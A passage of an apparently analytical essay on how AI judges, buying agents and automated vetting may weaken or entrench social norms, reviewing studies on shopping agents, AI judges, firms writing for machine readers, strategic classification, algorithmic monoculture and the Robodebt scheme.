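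Labels that implied approval had a larger effect than most product features. An "Overall Pick" badge raised a product's chance of selection from 10% to between 20% and 43%, depending on the model. People also rely on endorsements. Whether the agents' reliance on badges helps the norm link depends on who awards them. A buying agent that relies on a labour inspectorate's certificate passes on the inspectorate's norms, but if any firm can buy the badge, the agent's choice reflects only the firm's willingness to pay.

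Sellers could also gain from wording alone. Allouah and colleagues had a model rewrite one product's description without inventing features. This raised the product's share of purchases by an average of 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model. The change wasn't statistically significant in three-quarters of cases, but in one case, a phone cover, it was 23.6 points.

None of this shows whether buying agents lack a human norm. Price and ratings serve the buyer's self-interest, so they bear only on pragmatic legitimacy. Moral legitimacy depends on things such as whether children made the product, which the listings in ACES didn't include. A better test would add a credible report of unpaid wages to some sellers' listings, then compare how much more often models and human purchasing managers avoided those sellers as a result. If Allouah and colleagues had included such a report,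 their method could also have measured how large a price cut would offset it.

Microsoft's simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), comes slightly closer to testing a norm. Agents acting for customers searched for fictional restaurants and building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' own agents, and paid for an order. Customers could require certain features, such as a contractor's crew that had passed background checks.

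The researchers scored each purchase by its value to the customer minus the price, counting the value only if the purchase met every requirement. If a job is worth $1,000 to a customer, hiring a suitable contractor for $500 scores 500, while hiring one for $400 whose crew has not passed the required checks scores −400. When the system gave each agent the three best matches, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. Agents can evidently follow a norm when buying if a person states it and they are given good candidates.

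The models did worse when they had to search for themselves and had more businesses to choose from. In the restaurant market, increasing the number of search results from three to 100 reduced the total benefit to customers by 4.3% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses however many they could see. All of them tended to accept the first proposal they received, so responding quickly gave businesses 10 to 30 times as much advantage as quality did. Bansal and colleagues suspect that accepting first proposals contributed to the poor results with long lists, because more of the early offers came from unsuitable businesses.

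Real buyers could reduce this bias by making their agents wait for several bids, as public tenders already require. Without such a rule, the bias would favour suppliers with automated sales desks over a builder who answers messages after work. The market's data were synthetic, so the size of the effect may differ in a real market. The agents looked for background-checked crews only when customers asked for them, so the experiment tested whether models follow a stated norm, not whether they supply one the customer forgot to mention.

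### Precedent without sympathy

An AI judge can apply the right norm and still decide differently from an experienced person. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war-crimes case. They varied whether the materials portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court's decision followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. Posner and Saran report that 31 US federal judges showed the opposite pattern in an earlier run of the experiment.

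The result both supports and weakens the argument about lost norms. Courts are supposed to follow precedent and treat like cases alike, and the model did this better than the judges. A Washington Post column relayed in the University of Chicago Law School's *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post* observes that the judges' response to legally irrelevant facts could show either fallibility or wisdom. Lipsky noted that people want both impartiality and compassion.

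Students in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did, so strict application of the rules is not unique to machines. The professional judges may have looked beyond precedent because of something particular to them, perhaps their experience on the bench. If the same is true of regulators, replacing a newly trained clerk with a model might change few decisions, but replacing an inspector with 20 years of experience might change more.

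Posner and Saran tried several ways of instructing GPT-4o to decide more like the human judges, without success. In the résumé experiments, by contrast, a single instruction weakened the bias. But Posner and Saran tested only one model on one case, and newer models might respond to sympathy or to instructions about it. Posner has since given a public lecture on AI judges, and the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports his view that language models already influence legal decisions but are unlikely to replace human judges soon.

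Some lawyers see it as an advantage that sympathy doesn't affect the model's judgments. According to *Against AI Jurisprudence*, by Pruss and Allen, these lawyers argue that using a language model to interpret legal texts would leave less room for a judge's subjective choices and keep rulings faithful to how the public understands the rules. This is a legal version of the objection that models carry human norms, and Pruss and Allen reject it as a false promise. To apply a rule that bars "irresponsible" contractors, for example, someone still has to decide how to phrase the question to the model and whose use of the word should count, and those decisions can determine the answer.

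Mercy probably matters less for a large company than for a defendant facing prison, though it could matter a good deal to a family firm that depends on its licence. It is also open to abuse, since an inspector may grant exceptions to friends. Legislators can write some exceptions into the rules, such as extra time after a flood or a serious illness, and a model that follows precedent closely would probably apply them more evenly than an official would. The contractor whose certificate lapsed during a hospital stay would then keep the licence, but one whose only bookkeeper had just died might not, unless legislators had also provided for that case.

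## How firms change to suit machine readers

Firms that know how a bank or regulator will judge them can prepare for it. In the hypothetical worked example on selection, firms judged by a system that read their documents had a reason to improve their paperwork but not their conduct. American companies have been writing reports for software to read since well before language models could be used to vet suppliers, and researchers have measured how those reports changed.

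### Company reports written for software

Listed US companies file annual and quarterly reports with the SEC, which publishes them in an online archive called EDGAR. Investors use programs to download the reports in bulk, look for good or bad news and recommend trades. In *How to Talk When a Machine Is Listening*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2023) studied whether companies write differently when they expect programs to read their reports. In an earlier version of the paper, they reported that downloads of these reports by programs rose from 360,861 in 2003 to about 165 million in 2016.

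The archive's logs record only downloads, so Cao, Jiang and colleagues had to infer which readers were machines. According to their 2020 conference slides, they treated an internet address as a machine if it downloaded reports from more than 50 companies in one day, and they added requests labelled in the logs as coming from web crawlers. They counted each report's machine downloads over its first seven days. This count is an upper bound on machine readership, because a program might download a report and never analyse it.

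Their measure of machine readability averages five features of a report. Three are how easily a program can separate tables from text, extract numbers from the text, and identify what a table contains. The other two are whether the report includes all the necessary information without relying on external exhibits, and what share of its characters are standard. A report could score well on all five and still mislead its readers.

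Companies that expected more machine readers filed more readable reports. *How to Talk When a Machine is Listening*, a summary by the same researchers on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, says that an increase of one standard deviation in expected machine downloads was associated with an increase of 0.24 standard deviations in readability. If readability follows a bell curve, that would move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 59th, a noticeable but modest change. Other downloads had no meaningful relationship with readability.

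The relationship also holds within companies over time, so permanent differences between companies can't explain it. But this doesn't prove that machine readers caused the change. A company whose shares attract computerised traders might also have bought better filing software for unrelated reasons.

The researchers' study of word choice is a more precise test. Programs often judge the mood of a report by counting negative words. For years they mostly used a general list, the Harvard Psychosociological Dictionary. In 2011 Tim Loughran and Bill McDonald published a list for financial documents, which soon became a leading choice for algorithms. Someone writing only for people would have had no reason to start avoiding a word because it was on the new list.

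After 2011, companies with many machine downloads reduced their use of the Loughran-McDonald negative words relative to companies with few. Their use of the Harvard list's negative words did not fall, and rose slightly in one version of the analysis. Before 2011, the gap between the two measures had followed the same trend in both groups. Better business news should have reduced both kinds of negative word, so the companies were most likely writing for the software.

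Loughran and McDonald also published lists of words that suggest litigation (such as "claimant"), uncertainty ("contingency"), weak confidence ("possibly") and strong confidence ("always"). Frequent use of these words had predicted problems such as fraud, lawsuits and weak financial controls. After the lists were published, companies with many machine readers used fewer words from all four. But a company can avoid these words without fixing the problems they predict. If enough companies do so, programs that count the words should become worse at identifying troubled companies, although Cao and colleagues did not measure this.

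Managers also changed how they spoke. In 43,462 recordings of conference calls from 2010 to 2016, software rated the voices of managers at companies with more machine readers as more positive and, to a much smaller degree, more excited.

In the published version, Cao and colleagues added the finding that negative sentiment also fell in response to BERT, a language model available since 2018, so the effect isn't peculiar to one word list. They added, too, that the relationship was stronger among companies that needed outside financing, which fits the premise that firms adapt to the audiences they depend on. It was also stronger among companies with less to fear from lawsuits, which suggests that the prospect of defending a report in court restrains firms.

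Investors differ from regulators, and the study by Cao and colleagues measured wording, layout and tone of voice but not how the companies treated anyone. It is good evidence that firms change their presentation for machine readers. It is much weaker evidence that machine reading favors readable firms, because the faster trading it found after readable reports doesn't mean that those companies raised money more cheaply. Some firms may also go further and include text meant to mislead the software.

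### Gaming and real improvement

A program trained on old reports can't learn from them how companies will respond to the program itself. Cao and colleagues link this problem to strategic classification, a branch of machine learning about people who change their data to get a better decision. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) gives the example of a school that admits pupils partly by the number of books in their homes, because it predicts success. Parents who learn of the rule can fill an attic with books that nobody reads.

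Hardt and colleagues describe a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and the Contestant then decides whether to change his features, which subtracts from his payoff. Rejection is worth −1 to him and acceptance +1, so he makes a change only if it subtracts less than 2.

Suppose a buyer finds that suppliers with more than 100 staff certificates are usually reliable, and that a worthless extra certificate costs a supplier 0.05 on this scale. A supplier will buy up to 39 of them to pass, since 40 would cost the full 2 that passing is worth. If the buyer sets the pass mark at 140, a supplier that starts with 101 certificates will buy enough to pass, but one that starts with 100 will not. The buyer can then still separate suppliers at the original line, but reliable suppliers with 101 to 139 certificates must spend money on worthless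 ones.

This remedy depends on everyone facing the same costs. If software halves the price of a certificate for some suppliers, they can afford up to 79 extra ones. A supplier that starts with 61 will then pass, while one that starts with 95 and pays the old price will fail, so the rule partly selects for cheap paperwork. Hardt and colleagues found efficient ways to learn near-optimal rules for a broad class of costs, but showed that for costs in general, even getting close to the best rule is computationally intractable. In a test on spam reviews from a Brazilian social network, their method did better than a standard classifier even with only a little gaming and a rough estimate of the spammers' costs.

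In the game, the Jury wants to judge the Contestant as he was before he changed anything, so every change counts as gaming. That standard is too harsh for most norms. A regulator, for example, would be glad if its safety rule made a careless builder start training its workers.

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, distinguish useful effort from gaming. In their model, a person divides a limited amount of effort among several activities. The evaluator sees only the features that result from this effort and chooses how to score them. Their example is a student who can study, cheat on a test, or copy homework. Studying raises both the test score and the homework score, while each kind of cheating raises only one.

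The same reasoning applies to a builder with ten hours to spend before a safety review. An hour of real safety work adds two points to the builder's training log and two to its equipment log. An hour of forgery adds three points to one log. If the regulator reads only the training log, the builder forges it, because forgery earns 30 points and real work earns 20. If the regulator reads both logs and weighs them equally, real work is the better choice because it earns 40 points in total and forgery still earns 30, even though forgery is the quickest way to improve either log.

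A firm's best choice also depends on how the logs are weighted. If the training log counts for 80% of the score and the equipment log for 20%, ten hours of real work give a score of 20, and ten hours spent forging the training log give 24. Real work is the best choice only when neither log counts for more than two-thirds of the score.

Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that such weights exist unless the builder could replace an hour of real work with less than an hour of other activities without lowering any record. In the case above, forging what an hour of real work adds to the training log would take two-thirds of an hour, and doing the same for the equipment log would take another two-thirds. The total of 4/3 hours is longer than the real work takes, so a suitable set of weights exists. If the total were less than one hour, no scoring rule that rewards better records could make the builder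 do only real work.

AI could make forgery faster and bring the total below one hour. At five points an hour, forging both logs takes 2/5 + 2/5 = 4/5 of an hour, and no choice of weights would make honest work the better choice. The regulator could respond by also reading a third record that real work improves by two points an hour, such as a log of site inspections. Forging all three would then take 6/5 hours, and honest work would again be the better choice.

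| Records the regulator reads, weighted equally | Points per hour of forgery | Total from ten hours of real work | Total from ten hours of forgery |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 3 | 20 | 30 |
| Two | 3 | 40 | 30 |
| Two | 5 | 40 | 50 |
| Three | 5 | 60 | 50 |
| Three, with a tool that forges all of them at once | 3 on each | 60 | 90 |

In the last row, the builder uses a tool that writes three consistent records together. Each record improves more slowly than in the two rows above, but two-thirds of an hour with the tool replaces an hour of real work. Adding more records of the same kind wouldn't help, because the tool would write those too. A regulator worried about language models therefore gains less from asking for many documents than from asking for documents that the firm can't produce together.

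Real approvals differ in several ways from Kleinberg and Raghavan's model, which assumes that the evaluator knows how effort turns into features and that people respond perfectly to the rule. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) extends their approach to people who may not fully understand the rule or what affects their features, and who want to pass rather than maximise a score. That goal is closer to how licensing works. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people just short of the threshold choose manipulation, which is easier but may fail, over improvement that is harder but certain to work. If firms behave the same way, an inspector with little time should check most closely the firms that only just passed.

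Repeated reviews help the regulator. *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022) recounts that Harris and colleagues showed an evaluator can encourage a wider range of desirable behaviour when real improvements carry over to later rounds and gaming doesn't. If the builder's training adds two points to a log at each of three annual reviews, it earns six points, more than a forgery that earns five points once. A firm that expects to close or change its name within a year lacks this incentive to be honest.

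### When anyone can write a tailored application

A well-written bid can act as a signal of the kind the economist Michael Spence described in 1973. Such a signal works when good candidates find it easier to produce than bad ones do, so that only the good ones make the effort.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, examined what happened to this signal on Freelancer.com, a website where employers hire freelancers for short jobs. They studied about 61,000 small coding jobs posted from January 2021 to July 2024, which attracted about 2.7 million applications. Each applicant offered a price and wrote a short proposal. A language model graded the proposals on nine criteria, and the five that showed whether the applicant had read and understood the particular job counted double. A proposal nearly identical to another by the same person scored zero on those five.

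Before ChatGPT, a proposal one standard deviation better tailored to the job post raised a freelancer's chance of being hired as much as cutting the price by about $26, when the average bid was about $149. Employers had reason to value tailoring, because freelancers who spent longer on a proposal tended to tailor it better and, if hired, were more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The average applicant spent only about a minute and a half reading the post and writing the proposal.

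In April 2023 the site added a one-click tool for writing proposals. Among jobs posted after late March 2024, the same improvement in tailoring was worth only about $15, or $11 after Galdin and Silbert accounted for use of the tool. Better proposals no longer predicted that a freelancer would complete the job well. Among proposals written with the tool, those that took longer were less tailored on average, so employers who still trusted tailoring would have favoured applicants who had made less effort.

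Employers seem to have relied more on track records instead. The site calculates a reputation score, mostly from a freelancer's past performance, and uses it to rank applications. In the same estimates, the value of a one-standard-deviation better reputation score rose from about $28 to $46. But track records seem a poor substitute, because before ChatGPT, reputation and the other traits that employers could see explained only about 3% of the estimated variation in freelancers' ability. Similarly, a buyer that stopped trusting bids might admit only suppliers with a long history in its database, which would exclude capable new firms.

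To estimate the effect on who gets hired, Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market with no written signal at all, although proposals on the actual site still had some value. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of freelancers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. Average pay fell by 5%, which roughly made up for the loss of ability and left employers very slightly better off. A buyer in that position has little financial reason to look for a better signal, even though good workers lose out.

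In two related studies, AI improved weak applicants' letters most, but the studies differ on whether applicants benefited. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, also used data from Freelancer.com and found that access to the writing tool led applicants to tailor their letters more and made employers more likely to reply. *Labor market signals* (2026) found that language models improved cover letters but didn't lead to more interview invitations, because the gains were concentrated in standard passages that mattered less to recruiters. Both findings could be right if a tool helps applicants mainly while others lack it. In the second study, recruiters who learned that applicants were using language models placed more value on excellent letters written by people.

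The employers on Freelancer.com were human, so a signal can lose its value even when people do the judging. The same happens in the third case of the worked selection example, where every firm had good documents. Anyone who compares approvals before and after a regulator adopts AI should check whether firms also began using AI to write their applications at that time. Otherwise, they might blame the regulator's AI for a loss that human reviewers would also have suffered.

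### Firms that fit no category

A firm can also change its structure to suit a judge, for instance by selling a division that makes it hard to classify. Human judges already create some pressure to do this. In *The Categorical Imperative*, Zuckerman (1999) studied securities analysts, who advise investors and usually specialise in particular industries. If a company makes both steel and software, the analysts of each industry may see it as someone else's responsibility. Zuckerman argued that such a gap in coverage reflects confusion about what the company is, which reduces demand for its shares. He reported that among American companies from 1985 to 1994, the less coverage a company received from its own industries' analysts, the lower its share price, a difference he called an illegitimacy discount.

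That finding has not held up well. Goldfarb and Yan (2021), in *Revisiting Zuckerman's (1999) categorical imperative*, could not reproduce two of its three sets of results. Using data Zuckerman shared, they found evidence that a coding error in the original and differences between sets of analyst data caused the mismatch. The results were also not robust when they tried many other plausible assumptions and a later period. They concluded that the data provide little support for advising companies to seek out specialist analysts.

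Survey experiments by Thaler and colleagues still support the idea that people prefer firms they can classify, but Zuckerman's discount is not a reliable estimate of the size of that preference. Even a small preference means that human judgment is not a neutral baseline, because some unusual firms were already at a disadvantage when all analysts were human.

Software could make it easier or harder for an unusual company to get a fair assessment. A language model can read 30 pages about a company that a busy analyst would have passed over, and it needn't specialize in one industry. But if a program scores firms by how closely they resemble firms that won approval in the past, an unusual company will score poorly however good its conduct. An online form that accepts only one industry may also block the company's application before a model can assess it.

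Firms face more pressure to conform when lenders share a model. If ten lenders judge an unusual firm independently and each has a 20% chance of approving it, the firm has an 89% chance of getting at least one loan. If all ten use the same model and it gives the same answer every time, the chance is 20%. Real lenders are never fully independent, so the actual difference would be smaller. *Isomorphism through algorithms* argues more broadly that Facebook's algorithms and data-driven technologies can make organizations across an industry more alike. With a shared lending model, an unusual firm might have to become ordinary to get a loan, because no lender would judge it differently.

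### Which organizations would gain

None of these studies compared AI-run organizations, in which AI systems make most operating decisions, with other firms. Conclusions about AI-run organizations are inferences from how judges and applicants behaved in other settings.

Organizations with complete logs, standard structures and easily produced paperwork will probably have an advantage. A delivery company run by software would record every route, every driver's hours and the reason for each change, because the software needs those records to work. At a rival company, a dispatcher might hear that a driver sounds exhausted and send him home without recording it. A program checking both companies' files would find evidence of rest breaks only at the first, even if the second company's drivers were better rested.

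The cost of completing questionnaires would widen the gap between family firms and AI-run competitors. If a large buyer's questionnaire takes a family firm 40 hours at £30 an hour, each bid costs £1,200. If the firm wins one bid in three and makes a 5% profit, a contract must be worth at least £72,000 to cover its bidding costs. An AI-run competitor with the same win rate and profit margin that can complete the questionnaire for £10 breaks even on contracts worth £600. The family firm would stop bidding for small contracts even though no one had refused it, so a researcher who looked only at approvals and refusals would miss the effect.

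The quality of a firm's writing software might also matter. Pagan and colleagues included two small models that run on a laptop, to represent applicants without a paid subscription. Letters by these models came last on average, whether or not the evaluators also saw a CV. An AI-run firm would probably have better models. It might also use the same model as the judge and benefit from self-preference, though the evidence for this was weak when both texts being compared were written by models.

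Human-run firms could respond by becoming more like AI-run ones. A manager who learns that buyers want a documented reason for every shift change may hand the shift plan to scheduling software, even if the old plan worked well. The manager would choose software because it is the cheapest way to produce the evidence, without anyone having decided that it treats workers better. If many firms did this, automated judging would be one cause of the displacement of human decision-makers that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

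AI-run firms may not gain much, however. Large companies run by people have long had compliance departments, audited accounts and standard structures, so they may be the first to benefit. A firm with hardly any managers fits no familiar category, which could count against it with both human and automated judges. It would also be new and so lack a track record, which employers on Freelancer.com gave more weight to when they could no longer rely on proposals. Regulators may also insist on a named person responsible for the firm.

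Complete logs can hurt a firm too. Suppose two builders each have 30 near misses in a year, but one records all of them and the other records five. A program that counts recorded incidents will give the better rating to the builder that hides them, and the other will learn to record less. Kleinberg and Raghavan cite a similar concern raised by the writer Virginia Eubanks about a child-welfare tool that considered families' use of public services. Families might avoid food aid or public housing for fear that the tool would rate them as high-risk. An AI-run firm might find it harder to stop recording, since its software depends on the data, but it could still choose what to submit.

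### When complete records make compliance easier to check

Some machine-legible firms may be easier to hold to a norm, and this is the best reply to the worry about them. Kleinberg and Raghavan observe that an evaluator who could see exactly how people spent their effort could reward the right actions directly. Gaming arises because the evaluator sees only features that stand in for the effort. A complete record of what a firm did brings the evaluator closer to seeing the effort itself.

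An inspector who visits a delivery company once a year to check compliance with rules on drivers' hours, for example, sees a few drivers and a posted policy. A program that reads a year of vehicle data can find every shift that ran over the limit, so it could produce a stronger norm link than the inspector did. If the program favours firms with full vehicle data, it favours firms whose compliance it can check, which may be what a careful regulator wants.

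The reply holds only to the extent that the records are independent. An AI-run firm whose software makes the decisions, writes the logs and completes the regulator's questionnaire is in the same position as the builder in the last row of the table, because one change to the software could alter all the records consistently. The firm's logs might be accurate, but their completeness and consistency wouldn't prove it. A regulator would learn more by comparing them with records that other organizations keep for their own reasons, such as the insurer's claims, the bank's wage payments and the hospital's notes on injured drivers. To deceive the regulator, the firm would then have to fool or corrupt each of these organizations separately, which is likely to cost more than letting the drivers rest.

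## How standards are revised when few humans judge

Complete records help a regulator enforce a norm that is already written down, such as a limit on drivers' hours. But norms change, and the need for approval can lead firms to adopt a new norm only if somebody revises the rule for approving them. The people who judge firms do some of this revising, often without intending to.

### From an odd case to a new rule

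Suppose an agency licenses builders under a safety rule that covers falls, machinery and fire but not heat. As summers get hotter, the rule might change in five steps.

1. An inspector visits a site that meets every requirement and learns that two workers have collapsed in the sun.
2. She makes an exception by delaying approval until the builder puts up shade, or she reads the old phrase "safe working conditions" as covering heat.
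3. The builder complains, so her supervisor has to decide whether she was right.
4. Other inspectors hear about the case and recognise it from their own sites. A newspaper or a court may take it up.
5. The agency issues guidance on heat, and the legislature may later put it into law.

Officials who share a prejudice can spread it in the same way, and a cautious supervisor can stop a good idea at the third step. Still, each step depends on a person who notices something the rule left out and can act on it.

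Automation can keep criteria from changing. A program that checks forms won't check for workplace heat until someone edits the form. A language model is more flexible, because it can interpret "safe working conditions" as covering heat if its training text treats heat as a danger. But its interpretation may stay the same until it is retrained, and it can delay an approval only if its designers gave it that option.

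Fewer people may also notice odd cases. Forty inspectors who each visit 50 sites a year see 2,000 sites. If heat is making workers ill at 1% of them, the inspectors will find about 20 cases, enough to compare with one another. If the agency keeps two inspectors and uses software to review the files, the two will find about one case, which looks like bad luck. Software that processed hospital records might find all 20, but probably only if someone thought to ask about heat.

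Retraining can then entrench the old standard. Suppose a model decides 10,000 applications a year and officials decide the 200 that go to appeal. If the agency retrains the model on that year's decisions, 98% of the new examples are the model's own decisions. Appeals don't correct for this, because builders appeal refusals, not approvals. The training data therefore includes the builder on whose site two workers collapsed as an example of one that deserved its licence.

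### When many judges share one model

In an algorithmic monoculture, many decision-makers rely on the same or similar algorithms. This could easily arise in finance, where most regulators and firms in the Cambridge survey were building on external foundation models. As in the earlier example of ten lenders, every decision-maker may then refuse the same firm, even a sound one.

Suppose 10,000 sound firms each apply to five buyers, and each buyer wrongly refuses 10% of them. That makes 5,000 wrong refusals whether the buyers judge independently or share a model, but with a shared model the refusals affect fewer firms.

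| Outcome for the 10,000 sound firms | Five independent judges | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| All five buyers accept | 5,905 | 9,000 |
| Some accept and some refuse | 4,095 | 0 |
| All five buyers refuse | Fewer than 1 | 1,000 |

When buyers disagree about a firm, their disagreement helps people revise standards. A firm that four buyers have accepted can ask a fifth why it refused, and a buyer that keeps refusing firms that do well elsewhere has a reason to re-examine its criteria. If the buyers all use the same model, they never disagree, and each may take the others' agreement as confirmation of its own verdict.

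Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions even if it is more accurate than each human judge it replaces. They mention exclusion as a common concern, but their proof does not address it.

In a small example, two buyers, choosing in random order, each need one of three workshops. Only one workshop is good, and each can serve only one buyer. Each buyer's purchasing manager ranks the good workshop first 60% of the time, second 20% and third 20%. If the managers judge independently, the first to choose picks the good workshop 60% of the time. When the first manager misses it, the second prefers it to the remaining poor workshop 70% of the time. One of the buyers therefore gets the good workshop 88% of the time.

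Now both buyers adopt a model that ranks the good workshop first 70% of the time, second 15% and third 15%. They both miss it whenever the model ranks it third, so one or the other gets it only 85% of the time. Yet neither buyer gains by going back to its own manager while the other keeps the model, because its chance of getting the good workshop would fall from 42.5% to 40.5%.

The welfare losses in Kleinberg and Raghavan's calculations are small, about 4% in one case and far less in another. They disappear when the algorithm is much more accurate than the people, and they never arise under some assumptions about how judges err. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring market it models. These models measure welfare as the combined quality of those chosen, so they don't show whether approval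 follows a norm.

The best evidence from real decisions concerns job applicants. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained about 4.2 million applications to 156 employers, all of which used one vendor's algorithms between 2018 and 2022. The algorithms scored applicants on how they played online games and on average recommended against 41.8% of applications. If the decisions had been independent at that rate, about 3% of people who applied for four positions would have failed at all four, but 10% did. Of those who applied for ten, 4% failed at all ten, also more than chance would predict.

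The results of an earlier experiment, which sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies, closely match what independent decisions would produce. The two datasets differ in other ways, including the kinds of job. The vendor also used many of the same games for every employer and kept applicants' results for 330 days, so some of the agreement may come from shared evidence rather than shared algorithms. A credit file that every bank consults could similarly lead banks to agree about a firm.

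Exclusion was rarely complete, even when all the models came from one vendor. When Bommasani and colleagues had 495 models from one vendor assess a random sample of applicants, even the least successful applicant passed 52. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) likewise found that exclusion rose only a little when simulated employers used different models from one company rather than the same model. But *Monocultural Biases* (2026) argues that widely shared biases would create new patterns of exclusion instead of continuing old ones, so an audit designed to find familiar prejudices might miss them.

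People don't judge independently either. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) found that on one set of skin images, human judgments were even more alike than the models'. Bitektine and Haack's account of why people adopt the prevailing verdict suggests that people who judge firms would also judge alike.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) gives the fullest defence of shared models. If employers have 90 jobs and 100 applicants, ten people go without a job however many algorithms the employers use. A shared algorithm excludes more people than separate ones only if everyone above a fixed pass mark is accepted. Supplier vetting often uses a pass mark, so the table above describes vetting better than it describes competition for a single contract. A national licence also has a pass mark, but its applicants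 had only one judge to begin with.

The objection Hedden and Raghavan take most seriously is that a shared model may fail to explore. Suppose a lender makes ten loans to repair cooperatives and four default through bad luck, although the usual rate is one in ten. If it then refuses all such firms, it gets no new data to correct the mistake. If several lenders learn separately, at least one will probably have better luck and keep lending. In simulations of 1,000 successive choices between two options, society identified the better option more often when the choosers learned in separate groups. Hedden and Raghavan reply that most large online platforms do experiment, and that a single model that pooled several judges' information could outperform the separate judges. They add that discrimination may be easier to detect when outcomes depend on one algorithm, and that a regulator that found a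 fault in it could correct every decision-maker at once.

### Conventions among AI agents

Standards might also emerge from dealings between AI agents. If banks' agents and suppliers' agents exchange thousands of messages about what counts as adequate evidence, they could settle into habits that work as a standard even though no official chose them.

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, tested whether language-model agents form conventions. They had groups of 24 copies of a model play a naming game. In each turn, two random agents picked one of ten letters, and both gained 100 points if they matched or lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see only its own last five turns, and its instructions didn't mention a wider group. The groups settled on a single letter with all four models tested, and within about 15 rounds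 with three of them. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

Groups of agents could favour a letter that single agents did not. A Llama 3.1 agent with no history chose Q and M about equally often, but by its third turn it chose M 56% of the time, and groups of these agents tended to adopt M. A regulator that tested one copy of a model could therefore miss a bias that appears only when many copies interact.

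Once a group had settled on a letter, it kept using it until the researchers added agents that always used a different one. The share of these agents needed to overturn the convention ranged from 2% (one agent in a group of 48) to 67% (16 of 24), depending on the model and the letter. A similar experiment with people had found a threshold of about 25%.

A naming game is weak evidence about regulation, because the names Q and M are equally good and choosing one over the other harms nobody. A standard for working in heat can be better or worse than the alternatives, costs some builders money, and is backed by a statute. The agents also earned points only for matching, whereas an inspector and a builder often want different things. The dissenting agents followed a fixed instruction and risked nothing, unlike an official who contradicts a minister. Ashery and colleagues call for tests with more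 realistic norms, social networks and mixtures of models. Their experiment makes it plausible that AI agents could develop shared standards unprompted, but it doesn't show which standards they would develop or how hard it would be for a legislature to change them.

### Law that suits machines

Kulveit and colleagues extend the concern to the law. In their most extreme scenario for the state, AI systems play a dominant role in drafting and interpreting legislation. The resulting rules might favour "machine-compatibility over human understanding", leaving people unable to navigate them without AI assistance.

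For firms, this could happen through a series of sensible decisions. Suppose a ministry tests each draft rule by running it through several compliance programs and counting the cases on which they disagree. "Take reasonable care of workers" does badly because the programs classify many sites differently. A list of 300 numerical conditions does well, so the ministry adopts it. Firms get more consistent decisions, and applying the rule costs less. But the inspector who was worried about heat could act only because "safe working conditions" was vague enough to cover it. Under the list, she would have to wait for someone to add a condition for heat.

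The suggestion is speculative, and Kulveit and colleagues don't cite a statute that has changed in this way. Tax law drafted by people is already complex enough that many firms use an accountant. Some rules can also suit both software and people. "No outdoor work above 35°C without shade" is easy for software to check and clearer to a builder than "reasonable care". Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the complexity of legislation as a measure of how well people can understand it. This would help to test the idea, although complexity can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI.

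### The institutions above the judge

One could reply that society can maintain its norms without inspectors. Legislatures write norms into statutes, courts interpret them, voters remove governments that ignore them, and consumers can avoid firms they think behave badly. People can keep doing all of this while software checks the forms. Revision might even speed up, because an agency can update one program overnight, whereas retraining 40 inspectors takes months and some may resist, as Lipsky's teachers and police officers did.

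Kulveit and colleagues doubt that these institutions will check each other. Politicians might formally make decisions but rely on AI for advice on which laws to pass and even on what the law is. Institutions can also influence each other harmfully, as when the tobacco industry used its wealth to shape public policy and popular culture. This shows that the higher institutions can fail, but not that they usually do.

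A more practical difficulty is that the higher institutions usually learn about a problem from people closer to it. In the example about heat, the legislature acted at the fifth step because an inspector had noticed something at the first. A court needs someone to bring a case, and a consumer can't avoid a firm for mistreating its staff without hearing about it. The important question is therefore how well these institutions correct a bad rule once the human check beneath them is gone.

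### Robodebt

Australia removed such a check in 2015 with a scheme known as Robodebt. The scheme judged welfare recipients, not firms, and used simple arithmetic instead of AI, but the case shows how each of the higher institutions responded. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a later government inquiry, the Department of Human Services designed the scheme to recover supposed overpayments going back to 2010–11. It relied heavily on income averaging, which spread a person's annual income evenly over the year.

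A student might earn A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then stop work and claim benefits in the second half. Averaging the year's income gives A$1,000 for each of the 26 fortnights, so the student appears to have hidden A$13,000 while on benefits. Before Robodebt, officials treated a mismatch with tax records as a reason to make enquiries, such as asking an employer for payslips, which would have shown that this student owed nothing. Under Robodebt, recipients had to disprove the estimate themselves.

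The statute already contained the relevant norm, and it stayed unchanged while the program applied a different rule. An expert who wrote a report for the commission said in The Conversation that averaging was completely inconsistent with the policies governments had developed since the 1980s, a period in which parliament repeatedly amended social security law. The legal magazine LSJ reports that the Department of Social Services raised concerns in early 2015 about the need to change the law. The commission found that the proposal that went to Cabinet was misleading and did not disclose how officials meant to use averaging.

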